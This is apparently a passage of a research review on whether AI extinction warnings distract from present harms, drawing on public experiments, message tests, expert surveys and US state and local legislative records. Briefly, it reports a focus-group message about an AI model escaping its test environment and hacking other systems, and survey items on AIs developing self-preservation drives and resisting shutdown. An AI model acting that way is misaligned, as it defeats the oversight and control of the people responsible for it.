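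Hoes and Gilardi could test for this by comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate risks. The same data could show whether stories about present harms affect judgements of extinction. The article reports figures only for the effects of the existential-risk headlines.

Until recently there was also reason to doubt that extinction stories attract much attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained very rare, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news reports of suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

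Since Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post in September 2026, extinction stories have had far more opportunity to displace others than they had in 2024, but nobody appears to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments in that time. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* is the closest newer experiment. It found that introducing people to the idea of platforms where AI agents talk to one another without direct human involvement increased their perception of AI as an existential threat, especially among heavy users of AI. People's existing use of AI may therefore affect how they respond to such stories, but the result does not show whether their view of present harms also changed.

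### Laws, funding and agendas

Extinction warnings could also divert institutions without changing public opinion. A legislature might devote its one AI bill of the year to catastrophic risk while voters remain as worried as ever about jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts their findings with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

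In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the institutional claim into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from addressing present harms.

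Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both investment and fear of extinction. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is largely unsupported.

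These examples show that politicians did not abandon present harms, but they do not show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. If interest in every AI risk rose after ChatGPT, attention to bias could have grown, but by less than it would have without the extinction warnings. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

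Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs between reducing present harms and preventing extinction. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms but do little to prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues give an example of the two aims conflicting. Restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable system, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. A voter equally worried about both dangers would still have to choose between such policies.

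International summits offer some evidence that institutional attention can shift from one kind of risk to the other. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that the 2023 and 2024 conferences focused on AI safety, while policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit moved away from existential risk. It welcomes the change because resources are limited, which is also the starting premise of Richards and colleagues. A summit lasts only a few days, so a topic that gains time must take it from another. Budgets are less rigid, so spending on one topic does not necessarily reduce spending on another. Müller and Spielkamp note that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, but this took money from work on present harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone there.

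### Which warnings people find persuasive

A petition or advertisement has room for only one or two messages, so campaigners have to choose between them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

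Existential risk was the weakest theme overall. It came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract is wrong that it was weakest "across all demographics".

This does not conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines can change people's judgements. A message can raise someone's estimate of a danger and still be less persuasive than a message about their children. The test also can't show whether worries compete, because whenever a respondent picks one of the four messages as the most compelling, that choice counts against the other three.

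Forced choices also don't measure how worried a person is overall. Someone terrified by all 18 messages could make the same choices as someone barely bothered by any of them. The format therefore removes any effect of habitually giving high ratings, but it also removes the general level of concern that dominated Clearer Thinking's results.

The themes appealed to different people. Messages about weapons of mass destruction worked best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, women responded more than others to messages about children, and people aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality. Such weapons are one of the main ways AI could help cause a catastrophe, so the two themes closest to catastrophic risk did better at opposite ends of the age range. Age may therefore predict reactions differently for different kinds of catastrophe. However, each theme had only three messages, so the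 wording of each one matters a great deal. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the results for the whole mental health theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously and want to use these results to mobilise the public. They propose beginning with jobs, children and relationships, then pushing for measures such as safety testing and independent audits that could also reduce catastrophic risk. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that either tendency explains reactions to AI warnings.

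A newer test combined the two kinds of warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. One sequence worked with both sexes and both ideologies. It began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with a future catastrophe. Audiences on both sides evidently accept both kinds of warning in one argument, but we can't tell from their reactions to the whole sequence whether the ending made them more or less concerned about the problems at the start.

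## What divides AI experts and commentators

Focus group participants accepted present harms and catastrophe as parts of one argument, but AI researchers often treat them as competing priorities. Researchers also disagree widely about how likely catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or severely disempower humanity. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts it close to zero.

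In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller trace the case for putting catastrophe first to two writers. Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so people must learn to align it (make it pursue human aims) before they build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) use a podcast interview to reconstruct Yampolskiy's version of the case. In their reconstruction, he argues that keeping a self-modifying system safe forever would require extremely complex software to run without bugs for a century or more, that nobody has ever produced such software, and that an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt.

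AI ethics researchers start from systems already in use. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to blame the data and institutions that carry old inequalities into new decisions. Ethics researchers therefore ask whose values a system serves. They favour regulation, legal responsibility for harm and giving the people affected a say in design. Many also accept the distraction hypothesis. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Critics on the engineering side reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model.

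Roytburg and Miller argue against choosing between AI safety and AI ethics, because a safe system must be just and a just system must be controllable. They also argue that each field could borrow the other's methods. Safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model could help auditors find bias, and ethics researchers' ways of consulting the public could help decide which human values an AI should follow. This is a good argument for working together, but it doesn't settle which problem should get funding first.

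### How separate the two camps are

Roytburg and Miller also measured how often the camps collaborate. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed a paper as mixed if it matched keywords from both fields, and only 9.5% did. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners without regard to camp.

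Yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Both figures can be true because Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side, which makes the camps look more separate than they are. Within-camp collaboration was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. For each collaboration across the camps, there were therefore about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so about 4.92 of every 5.92 collaborations stayed within a camp. This matches the headline figure of 83.1% and leaves no collaborations for a mixed category.

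Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the safety and ethics camps fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from the overall structure of the co-authorship network. There is better evidence of a moderate gap in chains of up to five collaborations, which connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. Roytburg and Miller chose not to analyse citations, so researchers could read and use the other camp's work more than these figures suggest.

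Co-authorship is also poor evidence of what worries experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, from a list of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6% each). The average across all 24 risks was 12.5%, so even the leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as average.

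These totals don't show whether the same experts worry about both kinds of risk. The five-year limit also favours present harms, since someone who expects a catastrophe in 2040 had no reason to choose it.

### Surveys that asked researchers about both

In each of two older surveys, the same researchers answered both kinds of question. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019. Each researcher rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was to manage five issues drawn at random from a list of 13. The issues included biased hiring, job loss and privacy, as well as failures of critical AI systems and value alignment, defined in the survey as AI that is safe, trustworthy and in line with human values.

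Researchers rated the importance of almost every issue at about 2.5 on average. Bias in criminal justice and failures of critical systems were in the top five, while hiring bias and job loss scored about 0.3 lower than most other issues. Men tended to give lower scores on every issue. The researchers gave less importance to value alignment, job loss and hiring bias than a national sample of Americans did. So neither gender nor expertise separated the typical ethics concerns from the typical safety concern.

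But none of the issues was extinction, and a tendency to give low ratings could also explain the gender difference. Because the issues were randomly selected for each person, only about 67 people would have rated any particular pair, which makes correlations hard to estimate.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) addressed catastrophic risk more directly. It surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53%). Women were also more likely than men to call it unethical to release easily misused systems (74% and 53%) and to see the carbon footprint of large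 models as a major concern (78% and 51%).

Gender therefore predicted both worries in the same direction. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* suggests, as one explanation, that groups whom technology has already harmed more may have less faith in society's ability to manage dangerous technology later. If so, experience of present harms could increase worry about catastrophe, which is nearly the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. The survey doesn't test this explanation. Its catastrophe question also measures what people find plausible, while its questions on misuse and carbon measure what they find wrong or important. The survey predates ChatGPT, and only about 5% of eligible researchers took part.

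### Field's survey of views on catastrophe

Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree about catastrophic AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, which came from interviews with 42 AI experts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

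| Statement, shortened | Agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
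| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree that AIs will lack goals, that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AIs to have drives for self-preservation and to want researchers to be concerned. Field bases this conclusion on a network of correlations of at least 0.25 between statements.

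As with the four groups in the Pew survey, a single scale of worry could explain these correlations without separate worldviews. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said those risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with one belief from each worldview. The two beliefs are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

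Field also asked how well people knew four concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was -0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in agreement.

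Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But people who already fear catastrophe have more reason to read safety research, and some make it their job. The published averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. Their answers were so unusual that being a safety researcher would correlate at about -0.4 with thinking the risks are overstated. If being a safety researcher also correlated at 0.4 with knowing the term, these two links alone would produce a correlation of -0.16, most of the -0.23.

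Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. Participants rated the statements, read one of four short texts, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced AI or other dangerous technology. Participants' views hardly changed, and the texts did not differ significantly in their effects, though longer study of such material might have more effect.

None of the nine statements in Field's survey concerns bias, jobs, misinformation or any other present harm, so the survey cannot show whether the experts least worried about catastrophe were more or less worried than others about present harms. Present harms appear only in answers to an open question about misconceptions. One respondent said catastrophic risk comes more from slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality, than from a rogue AI. That person may see present harms and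 catastrophe as stages of one process. Field reports nothing about the respondents' politics.

### Arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast

Koçak and colleagues compared what experts and other commentators say in public, using interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, which covers technology and other subjects. Two AI models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results, yielding 1,943 conclusions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

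The models sorted the premises into five types:

- factual, about what is or was the case
- forecast, about what will happen
- causal, about what leads to what
- evaluative, about what is good or bad
- definitional, about what a term means

Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic and asked whether one person could hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs on extinction, 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Many optimists and pessimists about relationships were therefore making different points. For example, one person could believe both that chatbots comfort lonely people and that some users neglect their friends to talk to chatbots.

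When two conclusions clashed, the models looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table gives each type's share of root disagreements, with its share of all premises in brackets. The two shares would be roughly equal if people were equally likely to disagree about every premise.

| Type of root disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
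|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitional | 4% (5%) | 0% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people's past success in countering new dangers applies to one that leaves no chance to recover from a mistake. The debate on jobs centers on whether new work will replace the old, as it has before. On relationships, guests also dispute what counts as genuine human connection. The shares for values and definitions on that topic were not statistically significantly higher than expected, partly because only 65 conclusions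 took a side.

These results do not separate present harms from catastrophe. Job loss is a present harm, yet the argument about it resembles the argument about extinction more than the one about relationships. Guests' overall attitudes also varied among present harms. Of the conclusions that took a side, 89% were pessimistic about misinformation, 79% about bias and 35% about jobs, compared with 55% about extinction.

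The comparison of arguments is also between optimists and pessimists on the same topic, not between ethics researchers and safety researchers. Some guests did connect the two subjects. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for instance, argued that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job displacement. Of the 1,047 conclusions that covered more than one topic, 174 expressed different attitudes on different topics. Those cases come closest to the dispute between the two camps, but the main comparison of premises does not separate them from the rest.

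### Whether the arguments reveal ideology

Two people with identical politics can disagree about how fast AI will improve, so the podcast study doesn't directly show whether left and right disagree about AI. Political differences often appear as disagreements about causes and forecasts. For example, Americans' estimates of how much warming carbon emissions will cause divide along party lines. Similarly, someone who distrusts large companies may be quicker to predict that AI's profits will go to a few owners. The models would record that as a disagreement about causes or forecasts even if distrust of companies produced it.

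Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasons may differ from private ones, but offer two defences against having missed hidden conflicts of value. First, their method also recovers premises that speakers leave unstated, including 42.5% of the evaluative ones. Second, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also traced their disagreement mainly to causes and forecasts. Both defences are stronger if a hidden value is a missing step in the speaker's argument than if it influenced which forecast the speaker found believable.

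Podcast guests are also a poor sample of experts, because one host chose them and they include entrepreneurs and media figures as well as researchers. The results for gender show how much the choice of sample can matter. After adjustment for topic, profession and date, women's odds of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion on the podcast were about half those of men, whereas women in the NLP survey were more worried than men. Koçak and colleagues did not include guests' politics among their predictors.

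### Experts' politics

Direct evidence on experts' politics mostly describes where they stand overall. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% of the researchers placed themselves left of centre on a scale from 0 to 10, 14% chose the midpoint and 16% were to the right. The public was more evenly spread.

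The same survey asked whether AI systems with subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel, would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. Among researchers, 46% agreed, compared with 59% of the public. The main results compare researchers with the public, not left with right. Each person saw only half of the statements in that part of the survey, so about 290 researchers would have received this one, including roughly 47 on the right. With those numbers, a comparison of left and right would usually detect a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, but could easily miss a smaller one. The question is also an imperfect measure of worry about catastrophe, since someone who fears every advanced AI might see no extra danger in one that can feel.

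AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers people much closer to the safety camp. In 2024 the company posted on two online forums to recruit about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. About 55% of the alignment researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive. Only four alignment researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative.

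Only four of these researchers were conservative, so a left-right split could explain little of their disagreement. Even if the conservatives' worry differed from everyone else's by a full standard deviation, the correlation between being conservative and worry would be only about 0.18, explaining about 3% of the variance in worry. Progressives could still differ from the moderates, libertarians and others who made up most of the rest.

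Moral values varied more than party labels would suggest. Both groups cared little for tradition, but the effective altruists valued compassion more and the alignment researchers leaned further towards liberty. The effective altruists also rated AI risk as a somewhat promising cause, but less so than global health or animal welfare. Perhaps compassion draws people towards suffering that already exists. But the two groups differ in much more than their values, since the alignment researchers had chosen AI as their career and were about 90% men.

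One result links values to opinions within the safety camp. Cameron Berg, who worked on the survey, trained a statistical model to predict whether alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of all the personality traits and values in the data. Berg's comment doesn't include the direction or size of the effect. Someone can also fear catastrophe without supporting a pause, if they doubt that a pause would prevent it.

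AE Studio did not survey a comparable group of AI ethics researchers. If those researchers lean further left than safety researchers, ideology could help explain which camp people join, even though it explains little within the safety camp. To test this, researchers would need to ask members of both camps about their politics and both kinds of worry.

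## State and local officials: shared worry, division over racial bias

American state legislators are a better group for comparing the parties than AI researchers, most of whom lean left. Nearly all legislators are Democrats or Republicans, and they vote in public. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators about AI and traced how AI bills united or divided them in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). Similar shares of both parties called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but Democrats were much more supportive of formal regulation, and bills about racial bias tended to split the parties.

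The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and allowed staff to answer for them. Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%, and none were in California or Texas. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The comparisons between parties therefore depend on about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
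|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support data privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government needs to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
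| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

None of these questions is about extinction or loss of control. The closest is the question on autonomous weapons, which mentioned a possible "reckless arms race".

Legislators chose between regulating AI through formal rules, softer oversight such as monitoring and incentives, and self-regulation by companies. Most Republicans (53%) preferred softer oversight, and only 8% chose self-regulation. Of all legislators, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

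The sample is too small to show that the parties were equally worried. The 95% interval for the six-point gap in concern runs from about 10 points higher among Republicans to 22 points higher among Democrats. Testing whether party predicts views on regulation better than it predicts concern requires comparing the 29-point gap on regulation with the 6-point gap on concern. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, the difference between the gaps would have a *Z* of about 1.9, just short of significance. If they correlated at 0.3, *Z* would be about 2.3. Worried legislators were probably more likely to want formal rules, so the gaps probably do differ, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages alone.

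Jacobson and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which combines the answers into weighted totals called components. The first component accounts for as much of the variance as possible, and the next accounts for as much as possible of the rest. Among the 91 legislators who answered all the questions involved, the first component accounted for 53.9% of the variance. It contrasted enthusiasm for innovation with ethics, regulation and careful management, and was largely unrelated to party. The second accounted for 21% and reflected Republican identification and a preference for listening to the public.

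That result depends partly on which questions the analysis included. Jacobson and colleagues left out questions about specific uses of AI because the answers correlated strongly with general support for AI, but two of those uses, policing and autonomous weapons, had the widest party gaps in the table. The first component also combines concern about ethics with views on regulation, so it can obscure a division over formal rules.

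### Comparing legislators with the public

Jacobson and colleagues copied many of their questions from *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022). That paper surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, about seven months before the emails to legislators. The legislators and the public read nearly the same short descriptions of AI in use. On policing, for example, they read that some police departments use AI to predict where crime will occur, and that critics believe this only increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods.

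After the descriptions, members of the public rated how much they supported using, managing and regulating each kind of AI, whereas legislators weighed its risks against its benefits. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also recorded political orientation instead of party. The two surveys can therefore show whether politicians and the public divide in the same direction, but not which group is more divided.

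More conservative members of the public were less supportive of AI in general, but more supportive of predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Republican legislators likewise saw much less risk than Democrats in those two uses. But Jacobson and colleagues cite a later experiment on policing that doesn't fit this pattern. In it, Democrats among the public were more willing than Republicans to support police use of AI, even though they trusted the police less.

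On autonomous weapons, the 36-point party gap among legislators is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35 between party and the answer. In Clearer Thinking's survey, conservatism correlated with worry about these weapons at no more than 0.15 in either direction. The comparison is rough, but the result is what we would expect if ideology divided politicians more than the public. Some of the difference may instead come from asking legislators about benefits as well as risks, since a conservative could be very worried about autonomous weapons and still think the country needs them.

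O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology. Their full model, which included demographic traits and perceived benefits, explained 20% of the variance in support for government regulation of AI. Without the direct links from the four values, it explained 8%. Some of that difference is almost circular, because the scepticism scale includes the statement "I am worried about where all this technology is leading".

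Egalitarians were more supportive of AI, the reverse of the link that Stein and colleagues cite. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Someone who expects this could still worry about biased algorithms, but the survey didn't measure that worry separately.

Conservatives saw less benefit in AI and supported its use less, but were less willing to have the government regulate it. As in the Pew survey, views on regulation poorly predicted worry about AI.

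### Five bills in three states

Jacobson and colleagues examined how legislators behaved when they had to vote. They started from 19 AI measures that state legislatures passed between 2019 and 2022, most of which were meant to promote AI, study it or build expertise in government. They then picked out measures that regulated the use of AI, and compared five bills using votes, speeches and testimony.

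Idaho's 2019 bill covered pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The original version required evidence that the software was free of bias. In committee, supporters argued that such tools could bring racial bias into the courts. One representative replied that the tools did not consider nationality. A spokesman for defence lawyers called algorithmic bias a theoretical problem and said the real problem was the existing bail system, which favours people with money.

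The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then shifted to arguing that the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. After the bill narrowly passed committee, legislators removed the requirement on bias but kept public access to the documents behind the software. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

Both worry about AI and commercial interest were behind the bill. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting it. Bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail, which risk assessment helps courts do. The unanimous vote for transparency may partly reflect a well-organised industry protecting its business.

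In Illinois, a 2019 bill required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. It went through its House committee without debate and passed with support from both parties. In 2021 the legislature considered an amendment requiring employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and people hired if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as a modest way to learn how AI affects hiring, but a small group of Republicans in each house voted against it.

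The sharpest division was over Colorado's 2021 bill requiring insurers to test their systems for discrimination and report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, while ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or sought major changes. It passed on a party-line vote.

A year later, some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for a bill on facial recognition. It paused new purchases of the technology by police and public schools and set rules for its use. Six academics testified for it, and only two witnesses testified against it, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software.

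| Bill | Main subject of debate | Who had to comply | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk assessment | transparency, after an early dispute over bias | users and makers of court software | unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, video interviews | transparency and privacy | employers | support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, reporting on race | racial bias | employers | some Republicans opposed |
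| Colorado 2021, insurance | racial discrimination | insurers | party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | several risks, including discrimination | police, schools and other public bodies | some Republicans in favour |

### Why some worries divide the parties

Jacobson and colleagues attribute the pattern to AI being new. Neither party had a settled position on it, so legislators judged each bill by the older issue it resembled, and the parties divided when they already disagreed about that issue. A hidden formula in court software seemed like a new problem, so members of both parties could object to it without opposing their own party. Racial discrimination by insurers was a familiar problem on which they had already taken sides.

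This gives politicians a reason to choose carefully which issue they tie an AI bill to, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Chaney described the Idaho bill as being about technology and constitutional rights rather than criminal justice reform. An account of a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions also helped by interesting legislators who had earlier opposed the bill. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it look less like another fight over policing.

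The survey supports the general idea but does not point to race in particular. Legislators were at least as divided over autonomous weapons, which were described without mentioning race, as over policing, where the description did mention it. Both topics fall in areas where the parties have long disagreed. By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) surveyed 690 local officials for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* and, according to Jacobson and colleagues, found support in both parties for using AI to plan for natural disasters.

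Cost to business could also explain the division over these bills. Illinois's 2021 amendment brought racial bias into the debate, but it also added a duty to collect and report data, where the law had previously required only notice and consent. Idaho's bill lost its language on bias at the same time as a testing requirement that some people considered impractical. Colorado's insurers faced new duties, while its facial recognition bill mostly restricted public bodies. Asked which groups policymakers should listen to, Republicans in the survey ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Republicans may therefore have been responding to employers and insurers more than to the subject of race.

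Strictness alone cannot explain the votes, since Colorado's pause on facial recognition was tougher than a reporting rule and some Republicans still voted for it. The speeches are the best evidence that race mattered, because legislators argued openly about whether racial bias existed and whether AI made it worse. But only a bill that raised the issue of racial bias without burdening business, or the reverse, could separate the two explanations. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed. If party conflict killed other bills, their sample understates how often worries about AI divide legislators.

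If their explanation is right, ideology should predict concern about biased decisions better than concern about extinction, unless extinction has become tied to an older party dispute. Clearer Thinking's survey fits this, since it found a weak link between conservatism and lower concern about bias. However, none of the five bills dealt with catastrophic risk. A law meant to prevent catastrophe would probably still impose formal rules on private companies, and legislators who shared the worry could divide over those rules.

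### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A larger pair of surveys supports this distinction between worry and policy. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and cities. The samples included 524 officials in April and May 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and another 504 in May and June 2023. About 57% of the officials were Republicans and 36% Democrats.

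Officials reported which effects they expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050, not how much those effects worried them. Most expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%) and weaker data security (64%). A majority (56%) also thought AI would make war between great powers more likely, which was the closest outcome to catastrophe that the questions covered. Nearly half (48%) expected fewer jobs in their community, but 62% expected AI to speed up innovation in the country.

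Expectations differed significantly by party for only two of the 17 effects. Republicans were less hopeful than Democrats about physical health and quality of life, by about 0.36 and 0.32 points respectively on a five-point scale. These gaps are twice the published coefficients because Hatz and colleagues coded Democrats as 0, independents and others as 1, and Republicans as 2.

Views on policy were far more partisan. Republicans were significantly less supportive of 13 of the 15 policies in the survey, as well as of government regulation of AI in general. Doubling the published coefficients gives these gaps between Democrats and Republicans on the same five-point scale:

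| Policy | Gap |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.72 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.32 |
| Rules for AI in parole and sentencing | 0.79 |
| Bias audits for AI in hiring and promotion | 0.77 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.73 |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | 0.61 |

These figures describe only 2022, because the model allows the party gap to change between waves. The parties differ most on taxes and welfare, which divide them with or without AI. The gap on bias audits is only a little larger than the gap on general safety rules, and their margins of error overlap widely. Racial bias may therefore be just one of several subjects that bring out existing disagreements, and perhaps not the one that does so most strongly.

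The parties did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules or on banning police use of facial recognition. Privacy also had support from state legislators in both parties, and facial recognition was the issue on which some Colorado Republicans joined Democrats.

Sample size cannot explain why party predicted officials' policy views better than it predicted their expectations about AI's effects. Each official saw a random selection of the questions. Only about a third answered any given policy question, while more than half answered each question about expected effects, so the survey was better able to detect party gaps in expectations, yet it found fewer. However, many officials answered "don't know" about local effects, and Hatz and colleagues counted those answers as neutral, which could shrink real differences. When they instead estimated the missing opinions statistically,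 more of the differences in the study became significant.

One of the 17 expectations was about AI's effect on bias and discrimination, and party did not significantly predict officials' answers. So officials who disagreed about bias audits did not clearly disagree about whether AI would make discrimination worse. But 21% said they didn't know and 28% gave a neutral answer, which limited how large a party gap could be. The question was also about discrimination in general, while the debates in Illinois and Colorado were about race.

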